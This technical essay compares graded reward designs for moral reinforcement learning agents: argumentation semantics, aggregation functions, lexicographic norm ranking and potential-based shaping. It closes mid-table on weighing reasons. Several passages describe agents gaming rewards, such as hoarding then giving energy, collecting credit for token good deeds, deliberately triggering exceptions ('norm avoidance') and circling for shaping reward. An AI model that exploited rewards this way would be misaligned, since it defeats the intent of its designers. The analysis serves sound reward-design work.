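Some weights that depend on facts change in jumps. Dunne and colleagues suggest weighting the attacks between rival medical diagnoses by how well each diagnosis fits the patient's symptoms. In their example, two of the three symptoms for one diagnosis are strongly present, but only one of three for another, so the first attacks the second with a weight of (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. Each symptom counts as either strongly present or not, so as one gradually gets worse, the weight stays at 2 until that symptom counts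 as strongly present, and then jumps.

The same applies to excuses. If the shortage counts only after three steps without enough energy, the household's reward at 20 percent jumps from 0.67 to 0.75 at the third step. A degree that grows with the length of the shortage would remove that jump, but it would also raise an agent's reward slightly with each extra step of shortage. This is a risk if the agent can cause the shortage by emptying its battery.

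### One strong attacker or many weak ones

Under the h-categorizer, two attackers of strength 0.5 weaken their target as much as one attacker of strength 1. Amgoud and colleagues call this compensation and offer two alternatives for cases where it seems wrong. The quality of the attackers should probably matter more than their number when a Fields Medal winner contradicts three students about mathematics, while their number should matter more in a debate about who is the most popular YouTuber.

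The max-based formula uses only the strongest attacker:

final strength = base weight / (1 + strength of the strongest attacker)

The card-based formula, named after cardinality, uses mainly the number of attackers:

final strength = base weight / (1 + number of attackers + their average strength)

It counts only attackers with a base weight above 0. The table shows how the three formulas change the weight of a pro with a base weight of 1.

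| Attackers' final strengths | h-categorizer | Max-based | Card-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under the max-based formula, the grade does not change when a change affects only an attacker other than the strongest. A household with two equally strong attackers gets no credit for weakening only one. The formula also never removes more than half of the base weight, however many attackers there are. Its advantage is that repeating an objection has no effect. Under the h-categorizer, a designer who writes the same objection twice in different words makes it count more, just as extra thresholds did in AJAR.

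The card-based formula brings back the ten percent limit. At exactly 10 percent above the average, the degree of excess is 0 and the attacker doesn't count, so the pro has a strength of 1. At 10.2 percent, the degree is 0.01 and the strength drops to 0.50. From there to 30 percent and beyond, the strength stays between 0.50 and 0.33. This formula suits a debate in which each attacker is a person, but it is a poor match for fuzzy degrees, which are often just above zero.

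Amgoud and colleagues compare such formulas using 15 principles. For example, a stronger attacker should do more damage, and an extra attacker should leave its target weaker. The card-based formula satisfies 13 of the 15, as many as the h-categorizer. Almost all the principles concern which of two arguments should be stronger, and none limits how much stronger, so a formula can satisfy most of them and still produce scores that drop sharply where that does the most harm. A designer should therefore calculate the scores of a few realistic actions before choosing a formula.

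### Graphs with support

In many graphs, arguments can support as well as attack one another. For instance, "The agent gave energy to its neighbours" could support "the agent treated others fairly". QuAD (quantitative argumentation debate) is a method for such graphs that was developed for decisions in engineering design. It evaluates attackers and supporters separately and averages the results, but if there are no supporters, it uses only the attackers.

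Rago, Toni and colleagues point out in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016) that this switch makes the strength jump. An argument with a base weight of 0.5 and an attacker of strength 1 has a strength of 0. Adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises the argument's strength to 0.25, so an agent could collect a quarter of the full reward with a token good deed.

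Their replacement, DF-QuAD (the DF stands for discontinuity-free), removes the jump. In the form given by Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, it works in three steps:

1. For each attacker, subtract its strength from 1, and multiply the results to get A. Do the same with the supporters to get S. If there are no attackers, A is 1, and if there are no supporters, S is 1.
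2. Calculate d = A − S, which is negative when the attackers are stronger.
3. If d is negative or zero, the final strength is base weight × (1 + d). If d is positive, it is base weight + (1 − base weight) × d.

In the example with the token good deed, A is 0, S is 0.99 and d is −0.99, so the strength is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

If an argument has no supporters, its final strength is its base weight multiplied by (1 − strength) for each attacker. This is the fuzzy product "and" applied to "the argument has force, and attacker one does not, and attacker two does not". If the base weights are all 0 or 1 and the graph has no cycles, the arguments with a final strength of 1 are exactly the grounded extension. DF-QuAD can therefore grade an AJAR-style graph without changing its verdicts in clear cases. A shortage of weight 1 again excuses the household completely, and a clear case of hoarding cancels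 the whole gift.

Its weakness appears when a strength reaches 1. One attacker of strength 1 makes the product 0, so without supporters the target has a strength of 0 whatever its base weight, and other attackers make no difference. If a supporter also has a strength of 1, both products are 0 and the target returns to its base weight, even with ten such attackers and only one such supporter. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) attributes most of the missing guarantees of the QuAD methods to this saturation. A straight-line membership function that reaches 1 at 30 percent would cause saturation in the household's case, but a curve that only approaches 1 would avoid it.

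Support can also be too powerful. Amgoud and Ben-Naim describe an argument with a base weight of 0.1 that DF-QuAD raises to 0.991 because of a single strong supporter. They use the example of "Tweety needs fuel, since it flies like planes", which remains a bad argument even after someone confirms that Tweety flies. Their own formula raises the 0.1 only to 0.17. With E as the supporters' total strength minus the attackers', it is:

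final strength = 1 − (1 − w²) / (1 + w × 2ᴱ)

Here w is the base weight, which must be below 1 because at w = 1 the fraction would be 0 and the argument would keep a strength of 1 whatever attacked it. Values near 1 cause nearly the same problem for a reward, because the strength never falls below w². For example, a pro with a base weight of 0.9 stays above 0.81, and one attacker of strength 1 lowers it only to 0.87.

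Another common choice, the quadratic energy model, uses the same total E to compute q = E²/(1 + E²). The final strength is w × (1 − q) when the attackers are stronger and w + (1 − w) × q when the supporters are stronger. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) notes that this model is strictly monotone and DF-QuAD is not. Strict monotonicity roughly means that an extra attacker always lowers an argument's strength unless it is already 0. The drop can be tiny, though, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller. For example, an attacker of strength 0.1 lowers a pro from 1 to only 0.99.

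Alfano and colleagues propose a formula that avoids several of these problems. If an argument has only attackers, the formula subtracts half their total strength from the argument's base weight, stopping at 0. The next table applies these formulas to the household's pro, again with a shortage of weight 0.5.

| Formula | 30% or more | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-categorizer | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
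| Card-based | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1 |
| DF-QuAD | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Alfano and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

The last formula has a new flat region from 10 to 15 percent. In that range the degree of excess is at most 0.25, and the shortage subtracts 0.25 from the attacker, which reduces it to zero. The designer might want a shortage to fully excuse a small excess, but nobody chose the 15 percent limit deliberately.

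Alfano and colleagues also reduce the effect of the difference between an argument's attackers and supporters when both sides are large. They object that other methods treat two attackers against no supporters the same as 1,002 attackers against 1,000 supporters, although the second debate is almost even. In a reward, their correction can create a loophole. In their modified version of quadratic energy, an argument with two full-strength attackers has a strength of 0.2. Adding another full-strength attacker and a full-strength supporter raises it to 0.5. An agent could therefore improve its score by pairing each new wrong with a good deed, until the original wrongs hardly counted.

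The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of weights. Alfano and colleagues consider a claim with a base weight of 0.5, an attacker weighted 0.9, and supporters weighted 0.1 and 0.2. The claim's final weight is 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy, and 0.41 under a variant of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's formula. They report 0.62 for a fourth method, modelled on neural networks, but the formula they print for it gives 0.35. Using 0.35, all four methods lower the claim's weight, but their results differ by up to a factor of about two.

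*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), which applies DF-QuAD and quadratic energy to decisions by language models, puts weights on attacks and supports as well as on arguments. Each attack or support has a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. A shortage could then fully excuse heavy use but only half excuse buying from the national grid. The designer has to set a number for every argument, attack and support.

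### From strengths to a reward

A judge still has to turn the final strengths into one score. The simplest way is to do what AJAR's diff function does, with strengths in place of counts:

score = sum of the pros' final strengths − sum of the cons' final strengths

So far, the argument "the agent used too much" has only weakened the pro. If the designer also labels it a con, the judge subtracts its strength as well. The table compares the resulting scores with those from counting accepted arguments, where the con is true above 10 percent and false otherwise.

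| | Counting, 12% or 20% | h-categorizer, 20% | h-categorizer, 12% | DF-QuAD, 20% | DF-QuAD, 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of energy | 1 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Not short | −1 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.80 |

Under the h-categorizer, a household with a shortage now gains 0.45 by going from 20 to 12 percent, up from 0.19 when the argument was only an attacker. The excess counts twice, once through the weaker pro and once through the con. AJAR's 10 percent argument had the same double role, but the double counting is harder to notice in a graded graph because no single number shows it. The designer can avoid double counting by letting each concern either attack the pro or count as a con, but not both.

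Counting a wrong as a con has an advantage when an agent may do several things wrong. If three serious wrongs all attack one pro, they lower the score by 0.5, 0.17 and 0.08 in turn under the h-categorizer. Under DF-QuAD, the first lowers it by 1 and the others have no effect. If the wrongs are separate cons, each lowers the score by 1, so an agent that has done one wrong always has a reason not to do another.

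To keep the score in a fixed range, the judge can divide each sum by the number of pros or cons in the whole graph, as diff and grad do. It should not divide by the total strength of the arguments that apply, as AJAR's default function, simple, would do if strengths replaced its counts. With that division, an action with one con and no pros would score 0 whether the con had a strength of 0.9 or 0.1, and the gradation that the weights added would be lost.

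## Combining several moral values into one reward

An aggregation function merges the judges' scores into one reward. A poorly chosen one can lose the gradation in those scores, even if every score is finely graded.

### The average, the minimum and a weighted draw

Suppose three judges score an action 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1. AJAR's remaining option, which Chaput defines in *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, draws one of the scores at random and favours the low ones. It picks score fⱼ with probability

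P(j) = (1 − fⱼ) / Σ (1 − fₖ)

The three scores fall short of 1 by 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2. The draw therefore returns a score of 0.1 with probability 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, a score of 0.8 with probability 0.17, and a score of 0.9 with probability 0.08. The reward averages 0.28 over many draws.

Chaput bases the minimum on the Aristotelian principle that one should choose the action whose worst consequence is least immoral. As with the fuzzy "and", the reward rises only when the lowest score does, which pushes the agent to work on its weakest value. But if a badly designed graph never gives more than 0.2, the agent may get no signal about any other value.

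Chaput noticed this and designed the random draw so that other scores would sometimes be picked. They are, but improving a good score can lower the expected reward. If the 0.8 rises to 0.9, the draw picks 0.1 with probability 0.82 instead of 0.75, and the average reward falls from 0.28 to 0.25. In general, if E is the expected reward, raising a score that is already above (1 + E)/2 lowers E.

The draw therefore doesn't really solve the problem it was made for. With two judges, one of whom always gives 0.2, the expected reward peaks at 0.34 when the other judge's score is about 0.67. If the agent raises that score to 1, the draw always picks the first judge and the reward falls back to 0.2. The formula also divides zero by zero when every score is 1, though a designer can fix this by setting the reward to 1 in that case. The draw also makes the reward noisy. In the example with three judges,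 the reward's standard deviation is 0.32, which is larger than its average.

Chaput mentions leximin as an alternative. It compares the lowest scores first and uses the next lowest to break ties. But leximin only ranks actions, and the agent needs a number. A designer could approximate it by sorting the scores and giving the lowest the largest weight. The last column of the table does this with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

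| Scores | Average | Minimum | Random draw, on average | Sorted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

Sorted weights reward every improvement, and reward improvements to the worst score most, but they require setting more numbers. They seem a better default than the random draw. AJAR's test scores can't show which of Chaput's three functions is best, because each run was scored with its own reward.

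### When small goods pay for a grave wrong

When the scores are averaged, a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. Suppose a household leaves a neighbour without heating, and its inclusiveness score drops from 0.9 to 0.3. With four judges, this lowers the average by 0.15. If the household raises each of its other three scores by 0.2, the average returns to its original level.

LAJIMA's average also allowed such trades, but only in large amounts. A household that trimmed its purchases by 2 percent usually crossed no threshold, so it earned no reward to trade. With continuous scores, even a tiny improvement earns some reward. These rewards also add up over time, so fifteen steps with a gain of 0.01 each offset the loss from the cold neighbour, if we ignore discounting.

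Taking the minimum score as the reward prevents a high score on one value from offsetting a low score on another within a step, but good steps can still offset bad ones. Ten steps with a minimum of 0.8 add up to 8. Nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0 add up to 8.1, so the agent gets more reward by behaving terribly once.

A designer could add a veto, which sets the reward to 0 whenever any score is below, say, 0.3. This creates a new flat region, where raising the lowest score from 0.05 to 0.25 doesn't change the reward. Setting the reward in that region to the lowest score minus 1 would restore some gradation, giving −0.95 for a score of 0.05 and −0.75 for 0.25. But the rewards from two good steps could still offset either penalty.

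Alcaraz advises against making the penalty much larger, because if the task reward has no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to make a violation worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and add no further penalty for a second violation.

The objection about unlimited rewards is weaker for moral scores between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a penalty above 10 outweighs anything the agent could gain from a violation that is certain to occur. However, a 1 percent risk of a penalty of 10 lowers the expected total by only 0.1, and the agent can still accept that risk for a small gain. Occasional penalties of this size also make it harder for the agent to learn the difference between two decent actions whose scores differ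 by 0.05.

Alcaraz notes that if norms have weights, enough violations of minor norms become worse than one violation of a major norm. Giving grave wrongs more weight therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between them and minor wrongs. Some designers will want this trade-off, but those who want to avoid it need a way to rank values without adding them.

### Ranking norms above the task

Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, handles norms separately from the task. Its judge contains models of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, and uses their arguments to decide whether a norm has an exception in the current situation. If the agent breaks a norm and no exception applies, the judge returns −1 for that norm. Otherwise it returns 0. The agent learns two tables, one for the expected task reward and one for the expected violations.

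The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest task reward. This is called lexicographic selection, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In one example, a taxi is near a waiting customer and a parking spot, in a zone with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour.

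| Action | Expected task reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 70 | 80 | 1 |
| Drive at 50 | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 30 | 40 | 0 |

The taxi drives at 50, and would do so even if stopping on the road earned a million. If every action led to a violation, it would choose among those with the fewest violations. For episodes that end, Alcaraz also recommends not discounting violations. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unavoidable violation 20 steps away would count as only 0.12 of a violation.

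A strict ranking works best when ties are common, as they are when the judge counts whole violations. A finer top-ranked score produces fewer ties, so the other values matter less. With a continuous score, such as the degree of excess, ties almost disappear, and an action with an expected excess of 0.100 would beat one with 0.101 even if it were much worse in every other respect. Estimates that have not fully settled cause a similar problem, and Alcaraz gives the example of 0.999 and 0.998.

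To allow some flexibility, Alcaraz proposes δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose violation score is within a margin δ of the best. Suppose action *a* has an expected violation score of 0 and a task reward of 10, *b* has −1 and 20, and *c* has −0.2 and 15. Strict selection picks *a*. With a margin of 0.3, *a* and *c* both remain, and the agent picks *c* for its higher reward.

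The margin is a flat region that the designer chooses on purpose, and it has some awkward effects. It applies separately at every step, so a margin of 1 does not limit the agent to one violation in total. An option that the agent doesn't choose can also change its decision, which would be hard to explain to a passenger. Suppose *d* has a violation score of −0.4 and a task reward of 30. If only *c* and *d* are available, the agent picks *d*. If *a* becomes available, *d* falls outside the margin and the agent switches to *c*.

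Alcaraz tested strict and δ-lexicographic selection in a 10-by-10 grid, where a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a building. Norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The agents trained for 2 million steps, and Alcaraz then examined their learned behaviour in a separate run.

| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic version | Reward of 77, where the best possible without violations is 79 |
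| B | Waiting costs nothing before the pickup, and the pickup earns a reward | Best possible reward of 140.5, without violations |
| C | The speeding norm sometimes applies despite an exception | The taxi obeys the norm when it applies |
| D | There is a short cut across one pavement square | Strict selection avoids the short cut; a margin of 1 takes it, for more reward and one violation |

In version A, the taxi lost two points because it could not observe when morning was about to end, which affects whether it may stop on the road.

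These results show that an agent can learn a task under ranked norms in a small world. Alcaraz did not train an agent whose reward included a penalty for violations, so the results don't show whether ranking works better than a penalty. The experiment also treated each violation as either present or absent, so it doesn't show how well the margin works with graded moral scores.

### Separate rewards and forbidden actions

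Ranking still requires someone to decide which value comes first. Chaput next stopped merging the scores and, in *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, gave the learning agent a separate reward for each moral value, an approach known as multi-objective reinforcement learning. Many such systems then combine the values using weights, which Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin criticise as often hard to understand and insensitive to context. Weighting also requires treating an amount of one moral value as equal to some amount of another.

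Chaput's agent first discards any action if another action scores higher on at least one value and no lower on the rest. The remaining actions form the Pareto front. For example, if three actions score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) on two values, the agent discards the third because the second scores higher on both.

The agent then compares the remaining actions' scores with thresholds set by the user, one for each value. As *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* explains, each score here is the long-run reward the agent has learned to expect, divided by what it would expect if the action had always earned the maximum reward. If both thresholds are 0.5, the agent takes the action that scores (0.6, 0.6). If both are 0.7, no action passes, so the agent treats the situation as a dilemma and asks the user to choose. It remembers the choice and applies it in similar situations.

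This preserves the gradation of every value during learning, but the thresholds remove some of it when the agent acts, since any action that passes them all is acceptable. The user also has more to set, including a lower and an upper bound for each observation to define which situations count as similar. A household with eleven observations needs 22 of these bounds. A user could also set a threshold so low that the agent effectively ignores a value, and someone has to decide whether to allow that.

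For a few grave wrongs, it may be simpler to remove the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* suggests such a filter for a delivery robot that must not push people off a narrow bridge. Rescuing someone from the water takes a sequence of moves, so the thesis trains the robot for it as a separate task instead.

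Although a filter cannot grade actions, it rules out forbidden ones however much reward they would bring. But it checks actions one at a time, and Alcaraz points out that a permitted action can lead to a situation in which every option breaks a norm. The agent has learned only about task rewards, so it cannot then identify the least damaging violation.

### Hoarding, giving and convenient exceptions

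An agent can also exploit graded credit without trading one value against another. Chaput's household that hoards energy in order to give it away might earn rewards of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. Its average of 0.5 is higher than that of a household that earns a steady 0.4. Someone looking only at these rewards might suspect a problem but couldn't identify it. AJAR's record of active arguments would show "the agent stored too much energy" at the low points and "the agent gave a lot of energy" at the high ones.

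If the hoarding argument's attack on the credit for giving is all or nothing, the household can avoid it by hoarding just below the threshold. For example, if hoarding counts only from degree 0.8, a household that hoards to degree 0.79 and gives everything away keeps the full credit of 0.79.

A graded attack does better, but the household can still gain by hoarding. Let *h* be both the degree of hoarding and the degree of giving, since the household can give away only what it stored. Under DF-QuAD, the credit is *h* × (1 − *h*). A household that hoards as much as possible gets nothing, but one that hoards half as much gets 0.25. If the attack reaches full strength at a quarter of the maximum hoard, the household can get at most 0.06.

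A household can also evade the judge by storing energy, waiting one step and then giving it away. The judge would need a longer record of past actions to detect this. Chaput proposes such a record but did not test the hoarding example or the fix.

Alcaraz found a related problem in the taxi experiment. In version B, the taxi waited to pick up its passenger until the evening, when it was allowed to drive fast. It broke no norm, but deliberately made itself late so that an exception would apply. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. In another example, a household may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than it needs. It deliberately consumes slightly too little so it can buy cheap energy and store it until prices rise.

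An agent can have a legitimate reason to use an exception, such as when an obstacle forces a car to drive on the pavement. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the agent caused the exception. The agent counts as responsible if it took an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. Even when something else caused the exception, the agent should take a route that respects the norm if one exists.

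Alcaraz tested three rankings designed to prevent norm avoidance, on six small cases with no randomness:

- Lex minimises violations, then the use of exceptions that the agent caused, and then maximises the task reward. It behaved correctly in four cases.
- Lex-C also looks for a route to the goal that respects the norm, and was correct in five.
- Lex-O excuses an exception that arose while the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal, and was correct in all six.

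An agent that only maximised reward was correct in one case. Alcaraz designed both the cases and the standard of correctness, so Lex-O's perfect score mainly shows that it works as designed. Lex-O and Lex-C differ on one case, and the right answer there is debatable. A household consumes too little because it shares energy with its neighbours, and then uses the exception to buy more. Alcaraz thinks this is fine, but suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees.

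This approach requires learning more estimates, and Lex-C and Lex-O also need the designer to mark which states count as goals. The exceptions tested were either present or absent, so the tests do not cover graded excuses, such as a shortage that a household worsens by emptying its own battery.

### Partial credit that leaves the best policy unchanged

Some partial credit exists only to help the agent learn. Klassen (2016) gives the example, in lecture slides, of a bicycle that has to reach a goal several moves away. The final move has a reward of 100, and every earlier move has a reward of -1. The designer then adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a move forward has a reward of 2, while a move back still has a reward of -1. Going forward and back gains the bicycle 1, and without discounting it can collect more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment,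 when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It rode in circles around its starting point. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the same danger for a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball.

The solution is to charge as much for moving away as the agent earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state *s* a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising it is, and adds this to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*:

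F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Over a long run, the potential of each later state is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and this doesn't depend on what the agent does. The extra reward therefore shifts the value of every policy from that state equally, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy. If a run has an end, the final state should have a potential of 0, or the agent may gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

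In the household example, the main reward is the original ten percent rule, and the potential is the fair-use degree from the straight-line membership function at the last step. That degree is 0.5 at 20 percent above the average and 0.9 at 12 percent. With γ = 0.9, going from 20 to 12 percent adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31 to the reward, and going back changes it by 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45. The discounted total for the round trip is 0.31 − 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095, the same as for staying at 20 percent for both steps. The household is therefore rewarded for improving but cannot gain by getting worse and improving again.

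Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a designer can get the same effect as potential-based shaping without changing the reward. An agent that starts with the potentials as its Q-values makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the shaping reward.

The method also works with many learners. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) prove in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that it doesn't change the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. If the grid has several equilibria, though, the method may still change which one the households reach.

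With several judges, the guarantee depends on the aggregation function. It holds if each judge adds its own potential-based reward and the designer averages the results, because an average of potential-based rewards is also potential-based. It fails if the designer takes the minimum, because the additions no longer cancel. In that case, the designer should merge the judges' scores first and then add the extra reward.

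Whether to use a potential depends on what the partial credit is for. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains, a direct reward depends on the level of a score, while a potential-based one depends on its improvement. If 10 percent is a legal limit, and 12 percent matters only as a step towards it, a potential is the better choice. But it preserves the rule's flaws. A household that can never get below 12 percent above the average would get no more reward in the long run by staying there than by using 40 percent more than the average. If 12 percent is better for the neighbours, the reward should count it directly, so that the best policy changes.

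## Setting the weights and membership functions

Graded judges need numbers for the corners of each membership function, the conclusion of each fuzzy rule and the base weight of each argument. A designer can pick these numbers, ask experts for them or infer them from example cases. How practical each approach is depends largely on how many numbers there are.

### How many numbers a judge needs

The care robot that decides whether to open the curtains estimates distress from four inputs with three labels each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and someone has to decide for each one whether distress is low, medium or high. Assadi and Inverardi report 243 rules, but that figure also counts the three possible conclusions, and their algorithm goes through only 81 combinations. A fifth input with three labels would raise the number of combinations to 243.

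The membership functions need numbers too. For the heart rate of a 40-year-old, the robot uses 60, 90, 153 and 180 beats per minute. These four numbers define three labels because neighbouring labels share corners. Blood pressure and temperature also need four numbers each, so one age group needs 12 numbers and three age groups need 36. The robot also needs curves for "young", "middle-aged" and "old", a value for each level of distress, and the threshold of 0.6.

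A designer can shrink the rule base by combining the inputs in stages. Nine rules could merge age and temperature into one intermediate label, nine more could merge blood pressure and heart rate, and a last nine could merge the two results, for a total of 27. But the last stage receives only the merged labels, so its rules can't depend on which measurement caused a "high".

An argumentation graph needs fewer numbers than a fuzzy rule base. AJAR's affordability graph has 13 arguments, so it needs 13 base weights and a choice of gradual semantics. If each base weight is an importance multiplied by a degree, and a piecewise-linear function with two corners gives the degree, each argument needs at most three numbers and the graph at most 39. Adding an argument means setting up to three more numbers and deciding what it attacks, whereas adding a fuzzy input triples the number of rules.

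The graph needs fewer numbers because it relies on the assumption that one formula describes how all the arguments interact. A full rule table doesn't need that assumption, so its author can treat any combination as a special case, but has to think about all 81 cases. The dip in Dyoub and Lisi's first table, where a worse mental condition lowered the risk, suggests that people make mistakes when they do this.

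### Asking an expert to compare risks

*ff4ERA* (Dyoub, Letteri and Lisi, 2025) extends the fuzzy risk system for the patient who refuses medication, and scores three risks: physical harm, violation of autonomy and loss of trust. It builds its weights from judgements about which of two risks matters more, and roughly by how much. People may find these judgements easier than choosing exact weights, since most would struggle to say whether autonomy deserves a weight of 0.26 or 0.31.

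The expert compares the risks two at a time on a verbal scale, where "equal" counts as 1, "moderate" as 3, "strong" as 5, "very strong" as 7 and "extreme" as 9. In the example, physical harm is moderately more important than autonomy and strongly more important than trust, and autonomy is moderately more important than trust. Each reverse comparison gets the reciprocal value, so trust compared with physical harm is 1/5.

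| | Harm | Autonomy | Trust | Cube root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Trust | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 |

Dividing each root by their total gives weights of 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The method adds a fuzzy refinement that treats each label as a range, such as 2 to 4 for "moderate". Repeating the calculation for the low and high ends of the ranges and averaging the results gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, so the refinement makes almost no difference here.

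The comparisons can also be checked for consistency. If harm is 3 times as important as autonomy, and autonomy is 3 times as important as trust, harm should be 9 times as important as trust, but the expert said 5. The consistency ratio measures how inconsistent a set of comparisons is relative to random answers, and the usual limit is 0.10. This expert's ratio is about 0.03, so the inconsistency is minor. A low ratio shows only that the expert's answers fit together, and an expert with bad priorities could still have a ratio of 0.

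The paper miscalculates two of the roots and gets weights of 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. Further errors produce a ratio of 0.69, so it concludes that the expert should reconsider. The sample weights in its later simulations are close to the correct ones. The errors in the weights also change the order of the risks. The final score of a risk is its level, from 0 to 100, multiplied by a certainty factor and by its weight. Loss of trust scores 4.95 with the printed weights and ranks above autonomy at 4.57, but with the correct weights autonomy scores 4.2 and trust 3.7. Physical harm comes first either way, at about 28 with the printed weights and 31 with the correct ones.

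For autonomy, the certainty factor measures the system's certainty that the risk is *low*, yet raising it from 0.65 to 1 would increase the risk score by about half. This is another reason to leave certainty factors out of a reward.

With several experts, *ff4ERA* averages their answers and takes the reciprocal for the reverse comparison. Suppose one expert thinks harm is moderately more important than autonomy, and another thinks the opposite. Their answers are 3 and 1/3, which average to 1.67 in favour of harm. If the form had asked about autonomy first, the average would have been 1.67 in favour of autonomy. Multiplying the two answers and taking the square root gives 1, meaning equal importance, whichever value the form asks about first.

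Pairwise comparison works for a handful of items. Three risks need three comparisons and four moral values need six, but the 13 arguments of the affordability graph would need 78. The method also sets only the weights between risks. The authors wrote the rules themselves, but only 11 for 11 inputs, although complete tables for the three risks would have 189. As a result, no rule applies to a mildly ill patient in an average mental state with normal readings, and the formula for the risk level divides zero by zero. No rule covers low blood pressure either. The case study assumes a single expert, so it doesn't show how well real experts can use the method.

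### Finding out which numbers matter

A designer who can't be sure of every number can still use sensitivity analysis to find out which ones have the most influence. *ff4ERA* includes several kinds of this analysis.

The simplest check is to change one input at a time. In the paper's example, raising the severity of the illness from 1 to 10 with the other inputs fixed made the physical risk dip before it rose. Under the paper's membership functions, the risk is about 66 percent at a severity of 3, 62 percent at 4 and 83 percent at 7. The patient has a high temperature, which already triggers the rule for high risk. As the illness becomes "medium", a second rule also applies and pulls the result towards the middle of the scale. The paper attributes the dip to overlapping functions and suggests ways to remove it, such as narrowing "medium". It nevertheless concludes that the model satisfies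 its own requirement that a higher input should never lower the score.

This dip is harder to spot than the one in Dyoub and Lisi's table, because each rule looks sensible on its own and the dip becomes visible only when somebody plots the output.

The next test varied the four patient measurements, the certainty factor and the weight of physical harm all at once. It used thousands of random combinations to measure how much of the variation in the score each one explains by itself.

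| Number | Share of the variation it explains alone |
|---|---|
| Certainty factor | 25% |
| Weight of physical harm | 16% |
| Blood pressure | 12% |
| Severity | 10% |
| Body temperature | 10% |
| Mental state | 0.5% |

The two numbers supplied by experts together explain about 42 percent (the figure in the paper's text is above 60 percent), and the patient's four measurements explain about 34 percent. The remaining quarter comes from inputs acting together. These shares depend on the ranges used, which were 0.5 to 1 for the certainty factor and 0.4 to 0.7 for the weight. A narrower range for either number would have made it look less important.

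In a reward function, the weight on physical harm is a fixed multiplier. It determines how much autonomy or trust the agent will give up to reduce physical harm, but doesn't affect which actions reduce it.

Physical harm also stayed well ahead in all 500 trials that added random noise to the expert's comparisons. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.2, while neighbouring labels on the verbal scale are 2 apart. If the expert had answered "strong" instead of "moderate" when comparing harm with autonomy, the weight of autonomy would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.20, and autonomy and trust would have had almost equal scores. A more useful test would move each answer by one label and check whether any decision changes.

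### Learning weights from verdicts

People are often surer of the verdict in a particular case than of what any weight should be. Alcaraz and colleagues, in their work on weighing reasons, therefore start with cases in which the right action is known and search for weights that reproduce those verdicts.

Their model starts with reasons for and against each option. Other facts change how much a reason counts without being reasons themselves. An amplifier makes a reason stronger, an attenuator makes it weaker, and an undercutter cancels it. Each of these considerations has a default weight, which corresponds to a base weight, and a final weight once the others have acted on it.

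In the main example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is sitting next to you, and she stole a toy from another child earlier today. You can eat the cake or give it to her.

| Consideration | Effect | Default weight |
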